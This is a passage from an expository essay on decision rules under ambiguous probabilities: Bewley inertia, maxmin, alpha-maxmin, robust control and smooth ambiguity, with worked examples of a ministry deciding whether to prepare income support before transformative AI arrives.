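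| Wait | −100 | 0 | −50 | −5 |
| Small system | −62 | −6 | −34 | −8.8 |
| Prepare | −20 | −10 | −15 | −10.5 |

The small system has an expected payoff of −6 − 56*p*. It beats preparing only if *p* is below about 8.7%, and it beats waiting only if *p* is above about 13.6%. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so the small system is never the best choice, and Levi's rule rejects it. Walley's rule permits it because neither alternative beats it under every prior. Waiting does worse than the small system at the high end of the range, and preparing does worse at the low end.

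Levi's verdict seems better here. If the ministry tossed a fair coin between waiting and preparing, its expected payoff would be −60 in Early and −5 in Late, which is better than the small system in both states. Troffaes uses a similar mixture to question whether an act that only Walley's rule permits should count as optimal. The ministry need not actually toss a coin for the comparison to show that the small system is a poor compromise. Yet if the small system already existed, inertia would lead the ministry to keep it, even though none of its advisers thought it best, because neither waiting nor preparing would beat it under every prior.

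Interval dominance can make this worse. People who follow this rule give up an act only if the worst case for the new one is better than the best case for the old one. They know the range of results each act could bring, but they don't compare the acts state by state. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024) offer the rule in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* partly to explain why real people overlook options that are better whatever happens.

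Suppose the ministry sees the evidence described earlier, which raised its range for the probability of Early to between 14% and 75%. Every prior now favours preparing, so a ministry following Bewley's rule prepares. A ministry using the stricter rule keeps waiting, because the worst expected payoff from preparing (−17.5) is lower than the best from waiting (−13.6). But those two payoffs come from different priors, so the comparison treats AI as likely to come early if the ministry prepares and late if it waits, although the ministry's choice doesn't affect the date.

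The stricter rule also fails the background payoff test. Suppose medical advances add 100 to the payoff in Early, whatever the ministry does. Waiting then has a payoff of 0 in both states, and the worst expected payoff from preparing is about 2.3, so the medical advances change the ministry's decision about income support from waiting to preparing.

The rule can keep an act that is worse in every state. A ministry that already has the more expensive system, with payoffs of −22 and −12, would not swap it for the ordinary one even for free, because the ordinary system's lowest expected payoff (−15) is worse than the expensive system's highest (−12.5). Troffaes avoids this result by discarding such acts before applying any of the rules. Echenique and colleagues also allow a person to judge the new option by a wider set of priors than the old one, as a doctor might with a new treatment, which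 favours the status quo further.

When several acts survive, neither Levi's rule nor Walley's uses expected payoffs to narrow the choice further. The ministry may choose any survivor, though Elga notes that Levi adds a further requirement, which depends on the person's values. Neither rule refers to the status quo, so both pass the relabelling test, and fewer acts tend to survive as evidence narrows the set of priors. But an official who has always preferred waiting can wait under Levi's rule, and truthfully say that the rule allowed it, for as long as one prior in the set lies below 1/9.

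### When the status quo creates the doubt

In Bewley's theory, people start with a set of priors and keep the status quo because the priors disagree. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, instead starts with how a person would choose under every possible status quo, and with no status quo, and asks what these choices imply.

He assumes that the choices satisfy several conditions, the most important of which is status quo bias. If a person prefers one act to another when the first isn't the status quo, they strictly prefer it when it is. People also leave the status quo for anything better in every state, and a status quo that they would abandon doesn't affect how they rank the alternatives. For example, someone whose current plan is to eat pet food should choose between a French and an Italian restaurant as if that plan didn't exist. He also assumes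 the technical conditions of continuity and independence.

Ortoleva proves that a person's choices satisfy all of these conditions exactly when the person acts as if they followed this rule. They have a set of priors, and they leave the status quo only for an act with a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. If several acts pass, they score each one by combining its expected payoffs under the different priors, and they take the act with the highest score. They use the same score when there is no status quo. The score fills a gap in Bewley's theory, which doesn't determine which act to choose when more than one alternative beats the status quo.

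In a stronger version of the theorem, if the choices made without a status quo satisfy the usual independence condition, they follow a single prior, which lies inside the set of priors used when there is a status quo. A ministry with no status quo might use *p* = 0.2 and prepare. If the same ministry is already waiting, it may behave as if *p* could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep waiting, even though it has learned nothing new about AI. In another version, the person has two sets of priors and uses the larger one to decide whether to leave the status quo.

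The theorem concerns observable choices, so it doesn't prove that anybody has these priors in mind. It also assumes status quo bias, so it cannot show that the bias is reasonable. In Ortoleva's model, people who had no difficulty choosing before they were given a status quo can then keep to it as if the future were too uncertain to do otherwise. So when officials stay with a policy and cite uncertainty about the future, we can't infer that the uncertainty came first. It would be useful to ask them what they would choose if they were founding the ministry today.

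Ortoleva also finds that a status quo makes people more averse to uncertainty, in the sense that they become more inclined to hedge. If the status quo has the same payoff in every state, they also become more attached to acts with constant payoffs. If its payoff varies with the state, the effect is mixed, because people may favour acts that beat the status quo even though those acts are uncertain too. The second case applies to AI, since the payoff of carrying on as before depends on when AI arrives.

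### What people do with ambiguous bets

In the three experiments of *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (2006), Roca, Hogarth and Maule gave people a bet with unknown odds, then offered to swap it for a similar one with known odds. People preferred to keep the bet they had, although Ellsberg's urn problem suggests that most would choose the known odds. This held with and without money at stake, with different distributions of prizes, and whether the experimenters or the participants had picked the starting bet.

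This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep the status quo out of caution, because cautious people should have been glad to give up the unknown odds. Instead, they behaved as if they liked ambiguity when it was in the bet they already held. Bewley's and Ortoleva's rules both allow for this, because a bet with known odds need not be better than the ambiguous one under every prior.

Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested the possible cases separately. They recruited 143 New York University undergraduates, who earned about $16 on average. One gamble paid $10 if a white chip was drawn from a bag and $4 if a black one was. The students first compared this gamble with 15 others, in between unrelated questions. Each student then received a card for the gamble, was told that they now owned it, and chose whether to keep it or switch to each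 of the same 15 alternatives. Bags with known odds held 50 chips of each colour. For bags with unknown odds, the experimenters set the mix of colours using the last two digits of a stock index at the time of payment, so that nobody could suspect them of rigging it.

| Gamble the student owned | Gamble on offer | Increase in the chance of choosing the owned gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 points, not statistically significant |
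| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 points |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 points |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 point, not statistically significant |

In the two middle cases, a student who had been indifferent needed an extra 5–6% in expected payoff before giving up the gamble.

Bewley's theory correctly predicts no bias when all the odds are known, but it also predicts a bias when both gambles are ambiguous, where Maltz and Romagnoli found almost none. The main rival theory, that people feel losses more keenly than gains, predicts a bias in all four cases. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias depends on how dissimilar the options are. The samples were small (about 36 students per case if they were evenly divided), so the experiment could have missed a modest bias in the last row. The results also may not apply to running a ministry, which is very different from choosing between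 bags of poker chips.

Still, the pattern may be relevant to AI policy. Waiting and preparing both have unknown odds, so the ministry's choice should belong in the last row. But officials may see it as the second row, a choice between a familiar policy with known results and a new one with unknown results. If so, showing them how much the payoff of waiting depends on the unknown date when transformative AI arrives might weaken their attachment to waiting, though the experiment did not test this.

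### Refusing a sure gain

In the most influential argument against sets of probabilities, Elga considers two bets on any claim *h*, such as that it will rain tomorrow. He imagines someone whose probability for *h* ranges from 10% to 80%.

| Bet | Payoff if the claim is true | Payoff if it is false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25*h* |
| B | $15 | −$10 | 25*h* − 10 |
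| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 |

The person knows in advance that they will be offered A and then immediately B. They learn nothing between the offers and care only about money. Bet A is worth taking if *h* is below 60%, and B is worth taking if *h* is above 40%. The range includes values on both sides of each figure, so the usual rules for sets of priors let the person refuse both bets. They then end up with nothing, when they could have had $5 for certain by taking both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because at least one of the bets is worth taking at every value of *h*.

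Inertia makes the problem worse because it requires refusals that other rules merely permit. If having no bet is the status quo, a person who judges each offer alone must turn both down. Even someone who already held A would refuse to add B. A person could avoid this by comparing whole plans before the first offer, because taking both bets beats taking neither under every prior. But they would then have to stick to the plan, since applying inertia again after the first bet would lead them to refuse the second.

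A government that examines proposals one at a time could make the same mistake. Suppose one measure gains 15 if AI arrives late and loses 10 if it arrives early, and another does the reverse. If the government rejects each measure because experts disagree about timelines, it gives up the gain of 5 it would have had from adopting both, whether AI arrived early or late. Considering the measures together avoids this.

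Elga also rejects three other ways to defend using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The first is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that someone who thinks the evidence is too thin for a probability of exactly 45% should find it just as odd to value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. The second is to say that refusing A narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, so that the person then accepts B. By the same reasoning, choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket would give you a reason to expect rain. The third is to say that refusing A commits the person to a plan of accepting B. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to follow a plan for its own sake.

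Elga later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that people who judge options by their lowest expected payoff, and who foresee their own later choices, will take both bets. Chandler makes a similar objection in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. But judging options by their lowest expected payoff can lead people to pay to avoid relevant information.

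In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also argue that if Elga's reasoning worked, it would show that any two goods can be compared, which many people deny. The Encyclopedia adds that a set of priors could describe someone's beliefs accurately even if nobody had found a good rule for acting on it.

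These replies seem enough to defend the use of sets of probabilities, but they do much less to defend inertia. Refusing one bet may be reasonable when the odds are unknown, but it is hard to see what could justify refusing both while knowing that together they pay $5. Anyone who compares each proposal separately with the status quo is exposed to this kind of loss, which could grow as proposals come up more often.

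### Which option is the status quo in AI?

Bewley's rule requires someone to specify the status quo. In an experiment, the experimenter can do this easily by handing out a card. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found a substantial bias in how university staff chose health plans and pensions. They describe the status quo as doing nothing or as keeping one's current or previous decision. Doing nothing and keeping a decision are the same for someone with a pension, but they can differ with AI.

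Suppose a government is considering a law that would stop companies from training more powerful AI models until each design passes a safety test. The next generation of models may or may not be dangerous. The payoffs are the same as in the ministry's table, except that letting companies continue replaces waiting, and passing the law replaces preparing. The probability of danger again lies between 0.05 and 0.5, so the priors disagree.

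If the status quo is to have no new rules, inertia blocks the law. This is a natural status quo for a legislature, since doing nothing and keeping the previous decision both leave existing statutes unchanged. But a country that passed the same law last year would keep it on the same evidence about AI, because the proposal there is to repeal the law, and repeal isn't better under every prior.

*Continued scaling* means that companies go on training larger models with more computing power. If a company already plans to do this for years and that plan counts as the status quo, the rule allows a pause only if pausing is better under every prior. But a company that did nothing would not train another model, because it has to buy chips, secure electricity and start the run. If the status quo is instead the set of models that already exist, the rule allows the next training run only if the run is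 better under every prior. Both labels fit the same company on the same day, so the relabelling test doesn't need an imaginary neighbour here. When the priors disagree, the rule tells the company to continue under the first label and to stop under the second.

Some people take the status quo to be a world without advanced AI, like the one they grew up in, which would place the burden of proof on every new system. But Bewley's rule chooses between acts, and Ortoleva requires the status quo to be an option the person can actually choose. No single government or company can choose this world by leaving things alone. Keeping it, if that is possible at all, would take an agreement among many countries and a good deal of enforcement, with drawbacks and uncertainties of their own. So under present conditions the agreement is itself a change, and inertia means rejecting it unless it is better under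 every prior. If the agreement were already in force, leaving it would have to pass the same test.

People on opposite sides can confuse the stable conditions of the past with the policy they favour, and both can sincerely call themselves cautious. Some have those conditions in mind when they oppose new rules, and others when they defend a far-reaching ban.

One could defend inertia by arguing that a particular option should count as the status quo. A legislature might deserve special protection from hasty change, or the public might have a right not to bear new dangers that a company creates. These arguments are serious, but they concern rights and responsibilities, and they would be just as strong if everyone knew when transformative AI would arrive. Two officials can agree on the payoffs, the credal set and the inertia assumption, and still recommend opposite policies because they start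 from different baselines. More evidence about timelines would lead them to agree only if it were strong enough to make the same policy better under every prior.

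## Judging acts by their worst case, or by a mix of worst and best

Bewley's rule requires someone to specify which option is the status quo. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the foundations of a rule without this requirement, called *maxmin*. It scores each act by its lowest expected payoff over the credal set, then selects the act with the highest score.

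The labour ministry's advisers still put *p*, the chance of early AI, between 0.05 and 0.5. Over that range, the lowest expected payoff is −50 for waiting and −15 for preparing, so preparing is the maxmin choice. It is also the maxmin choice in the neighbouring country, where preparing is already the policy, so maxmin passes the relabelling test.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about a person's preferences. Most of these come from the ordinary theory of expected payoffs. The person can rank any two acts, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they rank A above C. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, they rank it at least as high overall. Their preferences don't jump when an act changes very slightly, and they prefer at least one act to another.

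The two distinctive assumptions concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds, such as a fair coin, decides which of two acts a person gets. *Uncertainty aversion* means that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone might consider a bet on red from Ellsberg's undisclosed urn as good as a bet on black. If they toss a fair coin to pick the colour, they have a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

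*Certainty-independence* means that a preference between two acts doesn't change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a constant act (one that has the same payoff in every state). Under the standard theory, the preference must stay the same when the acts are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only for constant acts because of cases like the urn. Mixing in a bet on red hedges a bet on black but not another bet on red, so a person who was indifferent between the two bets could reasonably stop being indifferent after the mixing. A constant act can't hedge one bet and not the other.

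They prove that preferences satisfy all these assumptions exactly when the person chooses as if applying maxmin to some set of priors. Only one closed and convex set fits any such preferences, where "closed and convex" means roughly that the set includes its endpoints and has no gaps.

### A drastic alternative

Suppose some officials want to go further and replace the whole benefits system at once. This *Overhaul* would protect people slightly better if AI came early but would be very wasteful if it came late.

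| Act | Payoff in Early | Payoff in Late | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 | −50 | −5 |
| Prepare | −20 | −10 | −15 | −10.5 |
| Overhaul | −15 | −60 | −57.75 | −37.5 |

Overhaul does worst when *p* is 0.05, where its expected payoff is −60 + 45 × 0.05 = −57.75. Wait's worst case is −50, so maxmin ranks waiting above overhauling, and preparing above both. If Overhaul were already the law and Wait were a proposal to repeal it, maxmin would still rank repeal above keeping the law, because it compares the acts' worst cases regardless of which act is new.

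Wait and Overhaul are close, and the choice between them depends on the ends of the advisers' range. Overhaul has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above about 41%, so the advisers disagree about which is better. If the top of their range rose from 50% to 58%, the worst case for waiting would fall to −58 and maxmin would prefer Overhaul. A single adviser with an extreme view could cause that change, which is a serious weakness when the range comes from asking experts.

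Maxmin also evaluates the two acts under different priors, using a 50% chance of early AI for Wait and a 5% chance for Overhaul. Interval dominance did the same and could keep an act that was worse than another in every state. Maxmin never selects such an act, because if one act beats another under every prior, its lowest expected payoff is also higher.

### Certainty as the default

When the priors disagree, Bewley's rule keeps the status quo. Gilboa and colleagues instead compare worst cases, and they work out what doing so assumes. They start with two rankings, one containing only the preferences that every prior supports and the other containing the choices the person finally makes. Two conditions connect them. Under *Consistency*, the final ranking keeps every preference in the unanimous one. Under *Caution*, the final ranking treats a constant act as at least as good as an uncertain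 act unless every prior makes the uncertain act at least as good. Given standard conditions on each ranking separately, Consistency and Caution hold exactly when the final ranking is maxmin over the same set of priors. Uncertainty aversion then follows without a separate assumption.

The reason is easiest to see with a slightly stronger version of Caution, called *Default to Certainty*, which makes the constant act strictly better wherever Caution makes it at least as good. Under this version, the only constant payoff exactly as good as Prepare is −15, Prepare's lowest expected payoff. A constant −12 is strictly better than Prepare, because Prepare's expected payoff is −15 under the prior of 0.5, so not every prior favors Prepare over −12. A constant −16 is worse, because every prior gives Prepare an expected payoff of at least −15. The same argument excludes every other figure. Wait is likewise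 worth exactly −50, so the ministry prepares.

Maxmin therefore has a default too, which is the act whose payoff is certain. The two defaults coincide for a player who can decline Ellsberg's bets, but not for the ministry. Business as usual yields 0 if AI comes late and −100 if it comes early, so it gets no advantage from Caution. None of the three acts is constant, though Prepare comes closest.

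Defaulting to certainty can mean giving up a higher expected payoff. Suppose insurers offered to take over the whole risk for a fee that left the country at −14 in both states. Under maxmin, the country would take the contract, because −14 is better than −15. Yet preparing has the higher expected payoff for every *p* below 0.4, which is most of the advisers' range.

Gilboa and colleagues themselves call the Caution axiom "quite extreme", and a 2009 working paper version gives an example. One act gains 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount. The other always yields 0. A person with no information admits every prior, including one that gives the bad state probability 1. The first act has the higher expected payoff under almost all of these priors, but under Caution the person chooses the sure 0.

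A common reply is that nobody has to admit every prior. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018), a survey of the field, discusses an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Maxmin ranks a bet on black from this urn below the same bet on an urn with 1 black ball in 100 if the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, but not if it ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. It's unclear, though, where the narrower range comes from if the person knows nothing about the urn. They might have reasons for thinking extreme mixtures unlikely, or they might be less bothered by uncertainty. Maxmin represents both the same way, as a narrower set of priors.

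A ministry that judges acts by their worst case could count caution twice. Forecasters who worry about being wrong may widen their range to be safe, and the ministry then considers only the worst point in that range.

### When early AI is good news

Suppose early AI would also bring the country benefits worth 150, whatever the ministry did. The background payoff test is whether this changes the choice.

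| | Original payoffs | With 150 added in Early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait: payoff in Early, in Late | −100, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Prepare: payoff in Early, in Late | −20, −10 | 130, −10 |
| Worst prior for both acts | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.05 |
| Lowest expected payoff of Wait | −50 | 2.5 |
| Lowest expected payoff of Prepare | −15 | −3 |
| Maxmin choice | Prepare | Wait |

Maxmin switches to waiting, although no difference between the acts has changed.

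The worst prior has changed. In the original example both acts do worse if AI comes early, so maxmin uses the highest chance of early arrival. Once the benefits outweigh the harm, both acts do better if AI comes early, so maxmin uses the lowest chance, 0.05. That is below the break-even point of 1/9, so the ministry plans for five quiet years. Applying a pessimistic rule to an optimistic view of AI has the same effect here as assuming stasis, even though nobody has assumed it.

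The switch occurs once the benefits exceed about 88. When they are exactly 100, waiting yields 0 in both states, so Caution favors waiting because its outcome is certain.

People with different hopes for AI could therefore reach opposite decisions for no good reason. A minister who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, as Cowen does, has payoffs like those in the second column, while one who fears the kind of takeover in Ord's definition has payoffs like those in the first. If both follow maxmin, the pessimist prepares and the optimist waits, even if they agree about the odds and about everything the new system would achieve.

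With the original payoffs, maxmin stops preparing only after evidence more than 8 times as likely under Late as under Early. With the benefits added, it starts preparing only after evidence more than 2.4 times as likely under Early as under Late. Bewley's rule has the same two thresholds, the first when Prepare is the status quo and the second when Wait is. In this example, adding unrelated benefits therefore has the same effect on maxmin as changing the status quo from Prepare to Wait has on Bewley's rule.

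The evidence test shows the same pattern. A ministry using maxmin can respond to evidence unless its probability range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the evidence. In that case, it always prepares under the original payoffs and always waits once the added benefits are included.

One could defend the switch by saying that wasting 10 hurts a country more if it has missed the benefits of AI. That may be true of money, but payoffs are supposed to measure value, so the table should already account for it. Likewise, if the benefits would make the country rich enough to improvise income support, preparing no longer saves 80, and the ministry should correct that figure. Ellsberg's players could instead say that certainty is valuable in itself. That defence is harder to refute, but it has nothing to do with when AI will arrive. Minimax regret avoids the switch because it depends only on differences between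 the acts' payoffs.

### Plans that maxmin later abandons

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the priors as the opinions of a board of experts. In one of their examples, a prime minister must choose between lockdown and herd immunity early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If all the experts favour one policy, the government adopts it. Otherwise, it judges each policy by the opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it. This is one way to formalise the precautionary principle. They show that a government following this procedure may regret its decision once it learns more.

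In the example of the AI company that might stop publishing its research, the ministry's advisers all start at 20% for Early and, whatever the company does, end up spread between about 8% and 43%. Suppose early AI brings the benefits of 150. Today the ministry prepares, because the expected payoffs are 18 for preparing and 10 for waiting. After the news, either way, the lowest expected payoffs are 0.8 for preparing and 3.8 for waiting, so the ministry cancels the programme, as it could have predicted before starting it.

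Bastianello and colleagues would prevent the reversal by adding members to the board beforehand. The new members combine one expert's view of how likely each piece of news is with other experts' views of what it would mean. One of them would take both the company's silence and continued publication as signs of late arrival. This member would already put the chance of Early at about 8%, so the ministry would wait from the start.

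This makes the ministry consistent, but only by giving decisive weight to an opinion none of its real advisers holds. With the original payoffs there is no such problem, because the top of the range is above 1/9 before and after the news, so the ministry prepares throughout. Bastianello and colleagues mention that following a single expert would also avoid inconsistency, but they see no objective way to choose the best one.

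### Mixing the worst case with the best

People aren't always averse to ambiguity. Suppose the urns contain balls of ten colours instead of two, in equal numbers in one urn and in unknown proportions in the other. Many people would then rather bet on the unknown urn, as Ellsberg noted and Hill (2019) points out in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*.

*Alpha-maxmin* allows for this. It goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, and it takes a weighted average of each act's lowest and highest expected payoffs:

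score = α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the best case counts, to 1, where the rule is maxmin. If someone knows nothing about the unknown urn, their chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so a bet on it scores (1 − α) times the prize. With α = 0.7, the bet is as good as a known 30% chance of winning. A person with that α would choose the known urn if it offers a 50% chance, but the unknown urn if the known one offers only 10%.

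For the ministry with its original payoffs, the scores are:

Wait: −50α − 5(1 − α) = −5 − 45α

Prepare: −15α − 10.5(1 − α) = −10.5 − 4.5α

Preparing is at least as good if 40.5α ≥ 5.5, so if α is at least 0.136. With the benefits of 150 added in Early, the scores become:

Wait: 2.5α + 25(1 − α) = 25 − 22.5α

Prepare: −3α + 60(1 − α) = 60 − 63α

Now preparing is at least as good if 40.5α ≤ 35, so if α is at most 0.864.

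A higher α means more caution, which favours preparing in the first case and waiting in the second. An appeal to caution therefore supports neither act until we specify whether early AI would be good or bad overall. A ministry whose α lies between the two thresholds, 0.136 and 0.864, prepares in both cases, so the background payoff changes the decision here only if the ministry's attitude is fairly extreme.

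Alpha-maxmin still uses only two numbers for each act, its lowest and highest expected payoffs. Both are lower for Overhaul than for Wait, so no value of α ranks Overhaul above Wait, even though some of the advisers think Overhaul is better. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a rule that ranks one act above another only when both numbers are higher. The paper compares this to how basketball commentators discuss a young player's "floor" and "ceiling". The rule settles more choices than unanimity does, since it ranks Wait above Overhaul even though the priors disagree. But it does not rank Wait against Prepare, with or without the added benefits.

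### Is one half neutral?

At α = 1/2, the added benefits don't change the ministry's choice. Each act's score is halfway between its lowest and highest expected payoffs, which is its expected payoff at the midpoint of the range, *p* = 0.275. Without the benefits, Wait scores −27.5 and Prepare scores −12.75. The benefits raise both scores by 150 × 0.275 = 41.25.

A weight of one half is neutral, making the rule behave like a single prior, only if the set is symmetric about a central prior, so that every prior has a mirror image on the other side. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) reports this condition from earlier work. A range for one probability is always symmetric about its midpoint, but a set of priors over three or more states may not be.

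Suppose the ministry splits Late into *Middle*, from five to twenty years away, and *Remote*, which is later or never. Each act has the same payoff in both as it had in Late. Three advisers have different priors, and the set contains those priors and every mixture of them. The set is a triangle, so it has no centre of symmetry. This time the benefits of 150 come only in Middle.

| Adviser | Chances of Early, Middle, Remote | Wait | Prepare | Wait, with benefits | Prepare, with benefits |
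|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 90%, 5% | −5 | −10.5 | 130 | 124.5 |
| B | 5%, 5%, 90% | −5 | −10.5 | 2.5 | −3 |
| C | 50%, 45%, 5% | −50 | −15 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Score at α = 1/2 | | −27.5 | −12.75 | 66.25 | 60.75 |

The ministry prepares if the benefits are left out but waits if they are included. Adviser C is the only one who thinks early AI likely enough to justify preparing. Once the benefits are included, C's figure for each act falls between A's and B's, so it is neither the worst nor the best and doesn't affect the choice. A ministry that averaged the three priors would put the chance of Early at 20% and prepare in both cases.

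### Who should set alpha?

α reflects how much weight to give bad possibilities when the odds are unknown. No fact about AI determines that weight, and choosing it seems to be a job for elected ministers more than for forecasters. Hill's survey describes a similar division of labour in climate policy, where scientists supply the factual judgements and society or its representatives supply the values. This division works only if the forecasters' range can be separated from the ministers' α.

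A person's choices alone don't reveal both how much weight they put on the worst case and what range of probabilities they consider. Frick and colleagues prove that choices can reveal whether α is above or below one half, but that different values on the same side can produce identical choices when paired with different sets of priors. For instance, a ministry with α = 0.75 and a probability range from 0.05 to 0.5 chooses exactly like a ministry that follows pure maxmin with a range from 0.1625 to 0.3875. An outsider who sees only their choices can't tell the bolder ministry from the better-informed one.

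The difference appears when new evidence comes in. Suppose both ministries have the original payoffs, and both see evidence 5.5 times as likely under Late as under Early. After they update every prior in their sets, the first still prepares and the second waits. So two ministries that have agreed on every past decision may react differently to the same evidence. Frick and colleagues give an example of this kind and conclude that this way of updating isn't well defined if we know only how someone chooses.

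Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* (2011) that, when the number of states is finite, one earlier method of separating the two works only if α is 0 or 1. Hartmann, in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021), found axioms for every α except one half, and regards the multiple descriptions as inherent in the rule.

In addition to the person's choices, Frick and colleagues record which rankings the person considers beyond dispute. These rankings hold under every probability in the set, so they determine the set, and the remaining choices then determine α. Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* uses bets whose odds are known only within stated limits. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on an event and betting on red from an urn of 100 balls, with at least 25 red and at least 25 blue. If they are also indifferent between betting against the event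 and betting on blue, their probability range for the event is 25% to 75%.

A ministry could apply the first method without much trouble. The advisers would publish their range, and say which policies every prior in it supports, before anyone discusses how cautious to be. The minister would then announce α, ideally before seeing the payoffs. An official who has already seen them and wants to wait can choose an α below 0.136 if early AI looks bad, calling it confidence, or above 0.864 if early AI looks good, calling it prudence.

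In another approach discussed in Hill's survey, advisers give several ranges, from a narrow one in which they have little confidence to a wide one in which they have a lot. The decision-maker then says how much confidence the decision requires, with more important decisions requiring more. This keeps beliefs separate from values, but if it were combined with maxmin, the ministry's choice would depend just as much on background payoffs. A wider range has a higher top, which favours preparing under the original payoffs, and a lower bottom, which favours waiting when the benefits are added.

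### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Maxmin takes every prior in the set equally seriously and ignores all others. *Robust control*, which economists have borrowed for problems such as monetary policy, has no such sharp boundary. The planner starts from one reference model that they think is roughly right, and looks for a policy that would still do well if the model were somewhat wrong.

*Variational preferences* are the general form of this idea. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes them as a worst-case calculation in which each probability distribution carries a penalty:

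score = lowest value, over all priors, of (expected payoff + penalty for that prior)

The penalty is added because an act is judged by its lowest total across the priors. A far-fetched prior has a large penalty, so it rarely produces the lowest total, even when the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside.

The general form relaxes certainty-independence, and *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains why someone might want to relax it. A person may prefer one act to another only because it is less ambiguous. If both acts are mixed with a large share of the same constant act, hardly any ambiguity remains, and the person may reasonably change their mind.

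In the version that the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent made standard in macroeconomics, the penalty is a number θ multiplied by the *relative entropy* between the prior and the reference model. For a prior *p* and a reference probability *q*, the relative entropy is:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they differ more. A high θ means the planner trusts the model. The table gives the ministry's scores with θ = 50 for two reference models, one with a 1% chance of Early and one with a 20% chance.

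| Reference chance of Early | Payoffs | Score of Wait | Score of Prepare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original | −3.1 | −10.1 | Wait |
| 20% | Original | −41.2 | −12.2 | Prepare |
| 1% | With 150 added in Early | 0.3 | −9.5 | Wait |
| 20% | With 150 added in Early | 6.8 | 0.4 | Wait |

The 1% model, which is close to the five-year figure from Davidson's central assumption, extrapolates from a calm past, so using it brings the presumption that nothing changes back into a procedure meant to guard against error. Under the original payoffs, the prior that produces the score for Wait gives early AI a chance of about 7%, which is seven times the model's figure but still below the break-even point. The ministry can truthfully say that it tested its policy against errors in the model, but it tested only against moderate ones.

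Lowering θ to 25 reduces the penalty on large departures from the model. The ministry then prepares, because preparing scores −10.1 and not preparing scores −10.7. The choice therefore depends on both the model and how far the planner trusts it. The forecasts of 2026 suggest that this trust should be limited. A penalty for departing from the August models from Kokotajlo's group would have discouraged the ministry from taking seriously the acceleration that the group inferred in November.

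In the last row of the table, the rule fails the background payoff test. With a reference probability of 20%, the expected payoff is 18 for preparing and 10 for waiting, but the rule selects waiting. The added benefits make late arrival the bad outcome, so the worst-case calculation shifts probability towards it, as maxmin did.

### Giving each prior a weight

The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses a weighted average instead of a worst case. It gives each prior a probability of being right, transforms the expected payoff under each prior by a function φ, and averages the results, weighting them by these probabilities. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as using the average prior. If φ curves so that losses count for more than equal gains, the rule favours acts whose expected payoffs vary little from one prior to another.

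Suppose the ministry gives equal weight to *p* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.5, so the average prior is 0.275. With strong aversion to ambiguity, for example φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/10), waiting is as good as a certain payoff of −43.2 and preparing is as good as a certain −13.0, so the ministry prepares. If early AI brings the benefits of 150, the figures rise to 8.4 and 3.9, and the ministry switches to waiting. With a straight-line φ, which means no aversion to ambiguity, it would prepare in both cases, so the background payoff affects the choice here only because the ministry is averse to ambiguity.

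Hill's survey credits the smooth model with cleanly separating beliefs, which are in the weights, from attitudes, which are in φ, so forecasters could supply the weights and ministers could supply φ. But advisers who couldn't agree on the probability of early AI may find it no easier to agree on the probability that each of their estimates is right. Partly for this reason, *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), which studies a central planner, uses alpha-maxmin instead. Alpha-maxmin needs only the set of priors and α, whereas the smooth model needs a probability for each prior and variational preferences need a penalty for each.

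## Minimax regret and robust decision making

Under maxmin, the benefits of early AI could change the labour ministry's choice even though the ministry had no influence over them. Minimax regret avoids this problem. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that Wald had studied a rule that judges each act by its worst outcome, and that Savage thought this rule was too pessimistic.

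An act's *regret* in a state is the gap between its payoff and that of the best act available in the same state:

regret(*a*, *s*) = (highest *u*(*d*, *s*) over all available acts *d*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

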